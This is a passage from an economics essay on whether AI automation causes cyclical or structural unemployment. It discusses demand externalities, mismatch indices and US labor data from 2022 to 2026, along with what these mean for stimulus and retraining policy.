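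Their figures imply that employment falls by about 13% in the slump, so output per worker rises by nearly 7%. Bivens took weak productivity growth as evidence against mass displacement by AI. In this slump, productivity would be growing fast while millions of people were out of work, so people would naturally blame automation. They would be right, but more spending would still put the unemployed back to work.

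### Two limits on what interest rates can do

Even a central bank that understood all this would have trouble with inflation in the early years. When machines take over some tasks, employers want fewer workers at the old wage. For everyone to stay employed, wages have to fall relative to prices, and since employers rarely cut pay in dollars, prices have to rise. In the first year of the simulation, capital's share of income rises from 40 to 41.5% while output hardly changes, so real wages have to fall by about 2% and prices rise by about as much. Once firms have built more machines, higher productivity pushes real wages back up and inflation drops slightly below the bank's target.

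This supports Cook's doubts about cutting interest rates. The model has no mismatch between workers and jobs, since any worker can do any job that humans still do, yet the central bank has to choose between some extra inflation and some extra unemployment. The choice is hardest with the so-so technologies that Acemoglu and Restrepo warned about.

Years later, the central bank may reach the zero lower bound: interest rates can't go far below zero, because people would hold cash instead of lending. While firms are building machines, their investment supports demand and raises interest rates. When the building slows, workers' weaker spending lowers the interest rate that full employment requires. In a version of the simulation where safe bonds start out paying 0.5% after inflation, the required rate eventually drops below zero. The central bank can't cut rates that far, and the economy gets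 stuck with high unemployment and little investment.

That result depends on where interest rates start. Fornaro and Wolf also assume the real rate can't fall below zero, whereas a central bank with 2% inflation can get it down to about −2%. With the Fed raising rates in late 2026, it seems unlikely to reach that floor soon, although it kept its policy rate near zero for seven years after 2008.

Because of these two limits, Fornaro and Wolf want the government to subsidize wages or cut the taxes that employers pay on them. In the example with *J* at 0.44, suppose output is back at $100. Employers pay $56 in wages, and the government adds $4 taxed from capitalists, so workers again have $60 to spend. If the capitalists pay the tax by saving less, they still spend $40, and together they and the workers buy all $100 of output.

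A stimulus check could restore spending just as well as the subsidy, but only the subsidy would make workers cheaper to hire, so employers could keep them on without raising prices. It works less well when the economy is already at full employment, because workers' extra spending then leads the central bank to raise interest rates, which reduces investment. Fornaro and Wolf also assume a subsidy too small to affect which tasks firms automate. A larger one might save some jobs from automation, but with smaller productivity gains.

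### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might automate even if every firm could see that this would cause a slump by destroying the demand they depend on.

Suppose ten firms compete for the same customers, who include the firms' own employees. Each firm has a clerk who costs $4,000 a month and could be replaced by software that costs $3,000. A clerk who loses the job spends $2,000 a month less at the ten firms, spread equally among them. A firm that replaces its clerk therefore saves $1,000 a month and loses $200 in sales, for a gain of $800. The other nine firms each lose $200 in sales.

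When all ten do this, each saves $1,000 but loses $2,000 in sales, so every firm is $1,000 worse off and ten clerks have lost their jobs. No firm would gain by rehiring its clerk, because that would cost $1,000 and bring back only $200 in sales. Economists call this a demand externality, since most of the damage from a firm's decision falls on other firms' sales. A monopolist would bear all the damage itself, so it would keep its clerks. The more competitors there are, the smaller the share each firm bears of the damage it causes.

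Firms can automate too much even when AI is much cheaper than workers. In an illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers replace 30% of their lost income. With many competing firms, each automates twice as many tasks as would maximize the firms' combined profits. These figures also imply that competition leaves profits no higher than if no firm had automated. AI that also raises output makes the problem worse, because each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating more, but no firm's market share grows when they all do this.

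They then check whether each of six policies changes a firm's gain from replacing one more person. A universal basic income raises sales at all ten firms whether or not they automate, so a firm still gains $800 by replacing the clerk. A 25% tax on profits reduces that gain to $600, so the firm still has a reason to replace the clerk. An agreement among the firms to limit automation would fail because each would gain by breaking it. Retraining and giving workers a share of profits help somewhat because they restore part of the lost spending.

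A tax of $1,800 per automated job, equal to the sales that the other nine firms lose, fully corrects the problem. The firm with the $3,000 software would now lose money by replacing its clerk. If the software cost only $400, the firm would save $3,600 and still gain after the tax. It should automate in that case, because the saving exceeds the full $2,000 of lost sales.

But the conclusion that only a tax works depends on the model having no central bank. Suppose policymakers kept total spending at the ten firms constant however many clerks lost their jobs, as a nominal GDP target tries to do for a whole economy. Replacing a clerk would then no longer reduce anyone's sales, and the externality would disappear without a tax, although the clerks would still need new jobs. The basic income fails in the model because it doesn't grow as automation spreads. An automation tax is therefore most useful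 for correcting the externality when stimulus can't keep spending up, for instance because inflation is already too high.

The problem would reverse if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs. They would spend more than before, and other firms would get most of the benefit, so firms would automate too little and the government should subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention building data centers as one way this could happen, but consider the reversal unlikely because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

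### Testing both models against the AI investment boom

Both models assume that owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers do. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, owners consume and invest, and the central bank can respond. In the basic version of *The AI Layoff Trap*, owners spend nothing in the industry, wages are fixed, and there is only one industry and one period. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax these assumptions, falling wages weaken the incentive to automate but don't remove the externality. Spending by owners can remove it, though in their illustration owners would have to spend half of what they save on wages.

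Owners are currently investing heavily in data centers, chips and power supplies, and this could more than make up for what displaced workers no longer spend. In the earlier example, if AI had raised capital's share from 40% to 41%, an extra $1 of investment for every $100 of output would be enough to prevent a slump.

The American economy in late 2026 is not in the slump that either model describes, since unemployment has been falling. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has been too small to cause the falling profits their model predicts.

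The combination of heavy investment, rising interest rates and inflation looks more like the early years of Fornaro and Wolf's simulation at full employment. But the resemblance may be partly a coincidence, because prices in the model rise when automation makes workers less valuable to employers, whereas the Fed's staff attributed actual inflation mainly to tariffs and input costs.

The boom may also be masking weak demand that would appear when it ends. Suppose AI raises capital's share to 44% while investment is booming, so capitalists spend $44 and output stays at $100. If investment then drops and their spending returns to $40, output falls to $91. Policymakers might mistake this for an ordinary investment bust like the one Bivens worried about, and expect demand to recover by itself in a year or two. But workers would still receive the smaller share, so the economy could need support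 for as long as that lasted.

Governments can restore spending quickly when they want to. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* (2026) notes that Western governments injected more than 6% of GDP during the pandemic and that jobs and output soon rebounded. The column argues that they might not do so again, because deficits are already high, voters remember the inflation that followed, and job losses from AI would be slower and more scattered than those from a virus. One-off payments would also be poorly suited to a lasting fall in workers' share of income. A permanent shortfall in spending would require permanently lower interest rates or a lasting change in taxes and incomes.

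### How a slump could speed up automation

Firms may also wait for a recession to automate, a possibility gwern raised against Yudkowsky. Installing billing software might disrupt a furniture maker's invoicing for a month. That could cost the firm $50,000 in late payments and lost orders when business is good, but only $20,000 when business is slow. If the software is worth $30,000 to the firm, it will wait for a slump. Managers also watch costs more closely when sales are falling.

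Routine occupations are those that mostly follow set procedures, such as clerical and factory work. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that these occupations' share of US employment has been shrinking since the 1980s, and that essentially all the job losses came during economic downturns.

The same occupations can account for America's jobless recoveries, in which output recovers well before employment does. Before 1990, employment grew by a little over 5% in the two years after a recession ended, but after the next three recessions it grew by just under 1%, according to figures cited in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017).

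The timing alone doesn't prove that machines took the jobs. Factories lay people off in any recession, because households put off buying cars and furniture. Some of the work also moved overseas. After 2008, one reason the jobs didn't return was that spending stayed weak for years.

Job advertisements are more direct evidence of what employers were doing. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, examined nearly 100 million online ads from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, and compared metropolitan areas that the 2008 recession hit hard with areas it hit less. In the hard-hit areas, ads became about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for education and experience, and 2 to 3 points more likely to ask for computer skills or for cognitive skills such as problem solving.

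Most of this difference remained at the end of 2015, when local job markets had largely recovered. Businesses in the hard-hit areas also bought more computers, and the firms that invested more tended to raise their requirements more. Hershbein and Kahn concluded that the recession had pushed firms to reorganize around new technology.

In the hard-hit areas, routine manual jobs declined and stayed scarce, and employers asked for much the same skills as before. Clerical, administrative and sales jobs did not decline relative to those in other areas, but employers demanded more of the people who held them and paid them somewhat better. If Ruth's employer followed this pattern, it would advertise for a billing clerk again after the slump, but would want one with a degree who could manage the software. The skills Ruth had when she was laid off would no longer get her the job.

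Employers may also have become choosier because they had so many applicants. If so, they should have relaxed their requirements as unemployment fell, and some did. *Downskilling*, a Boston Fed study of 82.5 million job ads, found that requirements fell between 2010 and 2014 as the job market improved. A strong job market can therefore reverse part of the increase in requirements that followed the recession, just as it led employers to hire the long-term unemployed in the late 2010s.

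Blair and Deming, in *Structural Increases in Skill Demand After the Great Recession*, found that the share of vacancies requiring a bachelor's degree rose by more than 60% over the longer period from 2007 to 2019, even though workers were getting scarcer for most of that time. This is good evidence of a lasting change but weaker evidence that the recession caused it. The increase was fastest in professional jobs and high-wage cities, while Hershbein and Kahn found the clearest effects in routine office work. Blair and Deming's data also leave out 2008 and 2009, so they can't show exactly when employers raised their requirements.

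### Why other countries didn't have jobless recoveries

Recessions and computers together are probably not enough to cause jobless recoveries, because other rich countries had both and don't seem to have had jobless recoveries. Graetz and Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. After 1985, GDP recovered more slowly than before, but employment didn't recover significantly more slowly. Industries that relied on routine work, or whose work robots could more easily do, had no worse recoveries than before.

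The United States was the exception. After 1985, hours worked in an American industry whose work was one standard deviation more routine than average grew about 2 percentage points more slowly in the first year of a recovery, compared with the earlier pattern. Across all 17 countries, the slowdown was about 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

This is a serious problem for the idea that technology alone turns slumps into lasting job losses, because these countries were adopting similar technology and losing middle-skill jobs too. Graetz and Michaels suggest several reasons why America might differ, without trying to choose among them. American firms may use technology differently, weaker unions may make it easier to replace people in a recession, or longer unemployment benefits may have slowed the return to work. Employers also have alternatives to layoffs. Some German manufacturers,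 for example, moved their workers to new tasks when robots arrived.

The quick recovery of US employment after the pandemic recession is another reason not to treat jobless recoveries as inevitable. But many of the people laid off in 2020 were only waiting for their workplaces to reopen, so employment could recover more easily than usual.

None of this evidence covers a recession in which employers already have capable AI. After 2008, a firm that wanted to cut its office costs could buy computers and give its remaining clerks more work. In a recession that started now, AI might let the firm do without most of its clerks, and job losses could be larger and more permanent than those Jaimovich and Siu studied.

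### Lasting losses from layoffs

A slump and automation could therefore reinforce each other. In the example where automation reduced output from $100 to $91, suppose more firms then automate because sales are weak, and capital's share rises from 44% to 46%. Output then falls to $87 (40/0.46). If stimulus had kept output at $100, firms would have had one less reason to automate further.

Stimulus won't stop firms from buying software that saves them money. Low interest rates may even speed up automation, because they make machines cheaper to finance and because firms in a boom have trouble finding workers. But it is better to lose a job when other employers are hiring, and better for everyone if the losses are spread out. In a passage quoted in the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, Hershbein and Kahn warn that when firms automate during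 recessions, the skills of large numbers of workers can lose value at once. If firms automated gradually, far fewer people would need retraining in any one year.

In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used Social Security records to follow American men who had been in their jobs for at least three years and then lost them in mass layoffs. They compared these men's earnings over the next 20 years with those of similar men who had kept their jobs, giving less weight to later losses. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings, compared with 2.8 years for men laid off when it was above 8%.

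Some of this difference may reflect which firms and industries shrink in a recession, so preventing the recession might not halve everyone's losses. The study also covers layoffs of every kind, so it can't isolate the losses caused by automation. Still, if Neil had earned $48,000 a year and fared like the average man in the study, being replaced by software would cost him about $134,000 in a deep slump and $67,000 in a strong economy. Successful stimulus could spare him up to half the loss, but he would need other help with the rest.

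## What evidence would tell the two kinds of unemployment apart

Stimulus can reduce the loss to Neil, the clerk whose employer replaced him with software, only if the economy has slack when he starts looking for work. He can't tell whether it does. He knows why his old job disappeared, but not whether other employers are turning him down because they have too few customers or because he can't do the work they need. Economists have to infer how much slack there is from statistics on job openings, hiring, wages, prices and output.

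### Job openings and the Beveridge curve

Job openings fall in a slump as unemployment rises, but they stay high when unemployment rises because of a mismatch between workers and jobs. Economists call the relationship between openings and unemployment the Beveridge curve. Say a country starts with 5% unemployment and openings equal to 5% of all jobs. A slump might move it along the curve to 8% unemployment and 3% openings. If unemployment reaches 8% while openings stay at 5%, the curve has shifted outward, which suggests that the country has become worse at matching people to jobs.

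The American curve shifted outward after 2008. *Mismatch Unemployment* (Şahin, Song and colleagues, 2013) cites estimates that unemployment was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than it would once have been with the same number of job openings. A similar calculation persuaded Narayana Kocherlakota of the Minneapolis Fed that stimulus couldn't do much, though he later changed his mind.

Early in a recovery, the Beveridge curve, which plots job openings against unemployment, can seem to shift even if matching is as good as ever, so it should be read with caution. An employer can post an advertisement in a day, but millions of unemployed people need years to find jobs, so openings can rise well before unemployment falls. Employers may also recruit half-heartedly when applicants are plentiful. AI could make openings even less reliable as evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar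 and Chen, 2026) warns that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

The Beveridge curve can distinguish weak spending from a mismatch between workers and jobs, but it can't distinguish weak spending from automation that leaves too little work for people to do. If software takes over billing and no new tasks appear, employers advertise fewer jobs for clerks and no more for nurses. Openings fall while unemployment rises, just as in a slump, so a central bank that relied on the curve alone would cut interest rates.

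### Lilien against Abraham and Katz

Job losses that are uneven across industries also look structural. In 1982 the economist David Lilien pointed out that unemployment tended to be high in years when employment growth differed most between industries. He inferred that many people were out of work because they were moving from shrinking industries to growing ones. He estimated that such shifts had caused half or more of the ups and downs in unemployment since the Second World War, which would have greatly limited how much stimulus could reduce it.

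*Cyclical Unemployment* (Abraham and Katz, 1986) showed that an ordinary slump could produce the same pattern. For example, service employment might normally grow by 3% a year and factory employment by 1%. For each percentage point that economic growth falls below normal, services would lose half a point of employment growth and factories 1.5 points, because people put off buying cars before they give up haircuts.

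| Year | Economy's growth relative to trend | Service employment | Factory employment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | +3% | +1% | 2 |
| Slump | −4 points | +1% | −5% | 6 |
| Boom | +1 point | +3.5% | +2.5% | 1 |

In the slump, a fall in total spending alone makes factories shed workers while services keep hiring. Most of the factory jobs would return if spending did, even though the economy seems to be moving from factories to services. The pattern arises because the slower-growing industry is also more sensitive to changes in spending. Abraham and Katz found that slower-growing industries also tended to be more sensitive across 11 American industries between 1949 and 1980.

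Abraham and Katz used job openings to decide between the two explanations. If people were out of work because they were changing industries, the growing industries should have been advertising for them, and years when growth was uneven across industries should have had more openings. The United States had no regular national count of openings, so they used help-wanted advertisements in the newspapers of 51 cities. By their estimates, when growth was one standard deviation more uneven, unemployment was about 0.7 points higher, other things equal, and advertisements relative to employment were about 9% lower. British data on job vacancies gave a similar result.

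This is a strong answer to Lilien, but movement between industries still matters. In *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered*, Brainard and Cutler measured shifts between industries by how much their stock returns diverged. They attributed about 40% of average unemployment to these shifts, but found that cyclical shocks better explained much of the change from year to year. So at any time, some people are unemployed because they are moving between industries, and recessions mostly add a different group.

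Some causes of unemployment don't fit neatly into either kind. The thesis *Sectoral shifts and aggregate unemployment* traced Lilien's pattern largely to oil prices, which raised unemployment while hurting some industries much more than others. Abraham and Katz also acknowledged that people who lose work in a shrinking industry may spend less and cause further unemployment elsewhere. Stimulus could cure this further unemployment even if the original shift was structural.

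### When AI and interest rates hit the same jobs

The same dispute has returned over AI. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen well behind in AI-exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, replied in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that Federal Reserve policy was a more likely cause. They consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to borrowing costs, and noted that these industries employ 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

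The Fed began raising rates in March 2022. Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked that March or April, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If higher rates reduced hiring in those occupations more than elsewhere, a comparison of exposed and unexposed jobs would make the Fed's effect look like AI's. In that case, lower rates might bring some of the jobs back.

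One way to check is to measure how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates instead of guessing from its industry. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this and found that jobs more exposed to AI were less sensitive on average. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but has little exposure. Their estimates cover broad occupations and don't separate young workers from old, so they can't settle the question on their own.

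Tucker's Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (2026) also found that exposed industries weren't unusually sensitive to interest rates, though rate changes might explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment in those industries.

These results weaken the interest-rate explanation, but the timing still supports it. If AI were the main cause, openings in exposed and unexposed occupations should not have diverged until late 2022. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) found that they diverged earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that causes other than AI at least partly explain the first declines. When they controlled for changes affecting whole firms, the decline among young workers was not statistically significant until 2024.

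Sweden allows a similar comparison because its central bank started raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues found that job advertisements in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others after rates began rising, with no clear further drop after ChatGPT. They found no correlation between an occupation's AI exposure and its sensitivity to interest rates, so something other than higher rates, such as the end of a post-pandemic hiring boom, may have contributed to the relative fall.

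A study of Sweden compared jobs within the same employer, which removes the effect of a company-wide hiring freeze. By early 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations. AI seems to have affected which people Swedish employers hired more than how many jobs they advertised.

Remote work is another rival explanation, besides interest rates. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) points out that the jobs most exposed to AI also tend to be jobs people can do from home, and remote work spread in the same years.

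Adjusting for every such difference can lead researchers to underestimate AI's effect. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers shrank by about half. Graduates could have been doing badly for some other reason. But if AI is best at the kind of work graduates do, the adjustment would remove part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

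### Who stops finding work, and how

A fall in total spending should make it harder for almost everyone to find a job, whereas AI should first hurt people in occupations exposed to it. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) develops a version of this test that doesn't group people by occupation. It compares people who are almost always employed with people who are usually in the labor force but lose work more often. Historically, the rates at which the two groups left unemployment rose and fell together over the business cycle.

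Borovičková and Macaluso therefore treat a fall common to both groups as a sign of weak demand, and a widening gap between them as a sign of structural change. They then check whether the gap comes from people in AI-exposed occupations. Before 2023, people with steady work histories left unemployment at similar rates whether their exposure was high or low, except for a brief period in the early 2000s as personal computers spread.

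This test can err in either direction. Abraham and Katz showed that a common shock may hit some groups harder than others. The opposite mistake is possible if displaced people start competing for other jobs. Suppose shops in a city hire 100 people a month from 400 applicants, so a quarter of them succeed. If 100 former clerks also apply, only a fifth succeed, and the odds worsen even for applicants who were never clerks. Someone looking at these figures might blame weak demand, even though software displaced the clerks. Stimulus could still help if extra customers led the shops to hire more people.

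Layoffs don't reliably distinguish automation from a weak economy, because employers can automate without firing anyone. If 2% of a firm's 100 clerks leave each month and the firm uses software to do their work and doesn't replace them, it has about 78 clerks a year later. A firm with falling sales could shrink in the same way.

Recessions don't follow a single pattern either. After 2008, according to Şahin and colleagues, the rate at which people became unemployed soon returned to normal, while the job-finding rate stayed low for years. Whether employers lay people off or hire fewer may depend more on how costly it is to fire people than on why employers want fewer of them. In Sweden, where employers generally have to dismiss their newest staff first, exposed employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people.

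A hiring freeze can also look like employers are cutting junior jobs specifically. Iscenko and Curto Millet describe an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers neither hire nor fire anyone for a year, the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. The other age groups stay the same size.

This is a good reason not to treat falling employment among the young as proof of automation. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and unexposed occupations are more alike in how much they depend on new entrants. An economy-wide hiring freeze can't easily explain that divergence.

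### Wages, inflation and productivity

Wages help distinguish weak demand from mismatch. In a slump, most employers have plenty of applicants, so pay rises slowly almost everywhere. If employers are short of nurses while clerks are out of work, nurses' pay should rise quickly and clerks' pay should lag. Iscenko and Curto Millet recommend watching pay as well as employment for signs of AI's effects, since a fall in demand for a particular kind of work would normally affect both.

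Pay may not respond for some time, though. Employers rarely cut the dollar amount they pay existing staff, so they may reduce hiring instead. Average wages can also rise when low-paid people lose their jobs. If a firm employs a manager on $80,000 and two clerks on $40,000 each, the average is about $53,000. When it lays off one clerk, the average rises to $60,000 without anyone getting a raise.

Inflation should fall when there is slack and hold steady or rise when the economy has reached its limit. Oil prices, tariffs and supply shortages can easily hide this relationship. If a tariff raises the price of furniture, inflation goes up whether or not employers could usefully hire unemployed clerks. Inflation may also fall less than expected in a slump if people trust the central bank to keep it near its target. In the early 2010s, this could mislead people into thinking that the United States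 had little slack left.

Another clue is whether equipment is in use. In a slump, machines sit idle along with workers because customers aren't buying what they make. If machines have replaced workers and spending is adequate, the machines stay in use. This test works better for factory robots than for Neil's billing software, which can prepare a thousand invoices almost as easily as a hundred.

Large-scale displacement of workers by automation should raise productivity growth, as Bivens argued, but faster productivity growth doesn't rule out weak demand. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation can cause both at once.

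A recession can also raise productivity without new technology. If a furniture maker's sales fall from 100 tables a week to 80 and it cuts its staff from ten to seven, output per worker rises from 10 tables to 11.4, because the remaining workers are under more pressure. American productivity rose quickly in 2009 while the economy lost millions of jobs. In other recessions, firms have kept staff they didn't need and productivity has fallen. A single year's productivity figure therefore can't distinguish automation from weak demand, and statisticians may later revise it substantially.

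### How many hires mismatch prevents

Şahin and colleagues went beyond asking whether mismatch existed and estimated how much unemployment it caused. They started from the idea that hiring in an occupation depends on both openings and job seekers. When there are many job seekers and few openings, another applicant adds little to hiring, and the same person might be much more useful in an occupation that was short of applicants. The simplest version of their mismatch index is

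*M* = 1 − the sum, over all occupations, of (share of openings)^*a* × (share of the unemployed)^(1 − *a*).

*a* measures how strongly hiring depends on job openings, and the researchers put it at about 0.5. *M* is the share of possible hires that the country loses because people are looking for work in the wrong occupations.

Suppose a country has only care work and office work. Care work has 70% of the openings and 30% of the unemployed, and office work has the reverse. For each occupation, the square root of the product of the two shares is √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.458. These add up to about 0.917, so *M* is 1 − 0.917, or about 0.08, and the country loses about 8% of its possible hires.

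Forty percent of the unemployed would have to change occupation to match the job openings. Lazear and Spletzer used this second kind of index in their study of the slow recovery. It gives a much larger number than the first because it counts everyone in the wrong occupation, including many who would have found jobs in that occupation anyway.

The loss of 8% of hires adds about 0.7 percentage points to unemployment. With a job-finding rate of 27% and a separation rate of 1.3%, unemployment is 4.6%. Removing the mismatch would raise the job-finding rate to about 29.5% (0.27/0.917) and lower unemployment to 4.2%. Unemployment would then fall further, to about 3.9%, because fewer people would be competing for the same openings.

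In the Great Recession, the share of hires lost to mismatch between industries rose from 2–3% in 2006 to 7–8% in mid-2009, then fell almost to its 2006 level. Unemployment rose by 5.4 percentage points between 2006 and October 2009. Şahin and colleagues attributed about 0.75 points of this rise to mismatch between industries and 1.6 points to mismatch between detailed occupations. Mismatch between counties accounted for only about 0.1 points, so there was little sign that falling house prices were keeping people in places without work.

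Occupational mismatch mattered most for college graduates. It accounted for about 24% of the rise in their unemployment, compared with 12% for people who hadn't finished high school. Graduates' unemployment rose much less overall, but their skills may have been harder to transfer.

The estimate of 1.6 points, or just under a third of the total rise, is meant as an upper limit. It assumes that people could change occupation at no cost, but even an ideal government would need time to retrain clerks as nurses. When the researchers allowed for differences in productivity and in how easily occupations fill their openings, the figure fell to about 0.9 points. However, finer categories would reveal more mismatch. If a town has plenty of jobs for web developers and plenty of unemployed web developers, the index shows no mismatch, even if the applicants know only outdated programming languages.

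Weak demand may also cause part of the mismatch that grows in a recession and fades in the recovery. Construction firms stop hiring when spending falls, so unemployed builders appear to be in the wrong occupation. Stimulus could eliminate some of this mismatch without retraining anyone.

Another weakness of the index as a test for automation is that it depends only on how openings and job seekers are distributed across occupations, not on how many there are. If AI eliminated half the openings in every occupation and the unemployed were spread in the same proportions as before, *M* wouldn't change. A low value can rule out a large mismatch between the occupations studied, but not a general shortage of work for people.

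### How sure policymakers need to be

Since none of these tests is conclusive, governments have to act while still unsure. How sure they need to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a government considers needless joblessness three times as bad as needless inflation, and rates the harms 3 and 1. Let *p* be the chance that unemployment is structural. Holding back does harm only if the unemployment is cyclical, so its expected harm is 3 × (1 − *p*). Stimulus does harm only if the unemployment is structural, so its expected harm is 1 × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.75, so stimulus is the better choice as long as the chance of a structural cause is below 75%.

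The weights of 3 and 1 are a judgment about how harmful each outcome is. If inflation were already high and a further rise seemed just as harmful as needless unemployment, the threshold would drop to 50%. This is one reason two central bankers could agree on the evidence about AI and still disagree about interest rates.

Independent pieces of evidence can move the probability past the threshold fairly quickly. Suppose the government starts with a 50% estimate that unemployment is structural, then sees a pattern of job openings that is twice as likely if it is. Its estimate should rise to 67%, and stimulus is still the better choice. If wages then provide equally strong, independent evidence, the estimate should rise to 80%, and stimulus is no longer the better choice. But if a supply shortage raised both openings and wages, the government would be counting the same evidence twice.

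The calculation also assumes that unemployment is wholly one kind or the other. If it has risen by two points, one from weak spending and one from mismatch, stimulus should be large enough to remove only the first. A government can start with a small stimulus and watch hiring and pay. If firms hire many more people and pay hardly rises, there was probably slack. If nurses' pay jumps and the clerks are still out of work, mismatch is more likely.

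This approach works best when the first step is easy to reverse. The Fed can change its interest rate at its next meeting, although the earlier change may affect hiring for a year or more. Repealing a tax cut usually takes longer, as it did in the United States in the 1960s. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because a cyclical problem can become structural while officials are still studying it.

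The government also doesn't have to choose between stimulus and retraining. A small training program adds little to inflation, so the government could offer Neil a course in electrical work at a 40% chance of mismatch, even though it wouldn't give up on stimulus until that chance reached 75%. If mismatch turned out not to be the problem, the main losses would be the tuition and some of Neil's time.

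## What American data from 2022 to 2026 show

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when about 3.6% of the American labor force was unemployed. Three years later the rate was 4.5%. It then fell to 4.0% by November 2026, although AI had become far more capable. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw the recovery picking up again in September after pausing for a few months. More than half of the rise has reversed, which would be surprising if most of it had been structural. But a recovery could easily hide a small effect of AI, and several groups of economists have looked for one.

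### Who was leaving unemployment more slowly

Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso made the most direct attempt to separate the effects of AI from those of the wider economy. They built on their comparison of steady workers, about 55% of the population, with frequent job losers, about 14%, by splitting both groups according to whether their occupations were above or below the median for AI exposure. The loosely attached 31%, who are often outside the labor force, form a fifth group.

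A group's contribution to the national fall depends on both its share of the unemployed and how far its own rate has dropped. If a group makes up 10% of the unemployed, and the share of its members who leave unemployment each month drops by 12 percentage points, the national rate falls by 1.2 points. A drop of only 4 points in a group that makes up 40% of the unemployed would lower the national rate by 1.6 points.

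Between July 2023 and March 2026, steady workers in highly exposed occupations had the largest drop of any group, but few of the unemployed are in that group. Frequent job losers in less exposed occupations contributed most to the national fall. Together with steady workers in less exposed occupations, they accounted for about half of it. Highly exposed workers accounted for at most about a third. Most of the rest presumably came from the loosely attached, since changes in the sizes of the groups explained less than 3%.

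Borovičková and Macaluso concluded that retraining people displaced by AI would reach an important group but miss most of those who were finding it harder to get work. They are probably right, but the exact share it would miss is less certain than it looks.

The exposure score, which dates from 2020, measures how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI patents described. Those patents predate modern chatbots, so a clerk whose work a chatbot can now do might count as less exposed. Suppose AI caused 40% of the fall, but the score put a quarter of the affected people in the less exposed half. Only 30% of the fall would then show up among exposed workers, and the other 10 percentage points would look like general weakness.

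The figure of a third could also be too high, because it includes the whole fall among highly exposed workers, some of whom would have had trouble finding work anyway. If half of their fall matched what was happening to everyone else, AI's share would be a sixth. July 2023 was also an unusually good time to look for a job, so part of the later decline was a return to normal.

The results may also depend on the dates and measure chosen. In a companion article, Borovičková and Macaluso report that between November 2022 and September 2025 the job-finding rate fell by 13 points among steady workers and 2 points among frequent job losers. In the Great Recession the falls were 19 and 10 points, so the recent gap is wider. But a 13-point fall in one group lowers the overall rate more than a 2-point fall in a group six times as large, which seems at odds with the finding that less exposed job losers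 contributed most. The results may differ because the decomposition starts eight months later and also counts people who leave unemployment by giving up their job search.

Even the similar gap of the early 2000s may have had causes besides personal computers. The dot-com crash also put many programmers out of work in those years because investors had stopped spending.

### A slightly higher natural rate

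Ahn and Carollo combined an exposure score designed for chatbots with a measure of AI adoption, based on how often employers in each industry asked for AI skills in job advertisements. They found that unemployment had risen most where exposure and adoption were both high.

| Group | Share of the labor force | Change in unemployment, end of 2022 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure, high adoption | 24% | just under +1 point |
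| High exposure, low adoption | 27% | about +0.5 |
| Low exposure, high adoption | 6% | slightly down |
| Low exposure, low adoption | 43% | +0.4 |

If the 0.4-point rise in the last group reflects the general job market, the extra rise in the two high-exposure groups adds about 0.15 points to national unemployment.

Nearly all of the difference came from slower hiring, as job-loss rates changed by similar amounts in every group. People in highly exposed jobs also switched employers less, and from about 2025 they more often reported that their duties had changed while they stayed in the same job. Their advantage in annual wage growth shrank too. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average had wage growth about 0.8 percentage points faster before chatbots and about 0.4 points faster afterwards. These changes fit weaker demand for exposed workers, although they are still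 much less likely to be unemployed than people in unexposed jobs.

To find out how much of the change might last, Ahn and Carollo estimated the natural rate of unemployment in two ways. One uses the spread of job-finding chances across people. If the chances become more unequal, more of the unemployed are stuck where hiring is weak. The formula is

rise in structural unemployment ≈ *U* × Δσ / (*a* × *f* × √(2π)),

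where *U* is the unemployment rate, *f* is the job-finding rate, *a* is how strongly hiring responds to job openings, and Δσ is the increase in the standard deviation of job-finding chances. AI factors increased that standard deviation by 0.8 percentage points after late 2022. With *U* at 4%, *f* at 0.3 and *a* at 0.3, structural unemployment rises by about 0.14 points. With *a* at 0.5, the value that Şahin and colleagues used for their mismatch index, it rises by 0.09.

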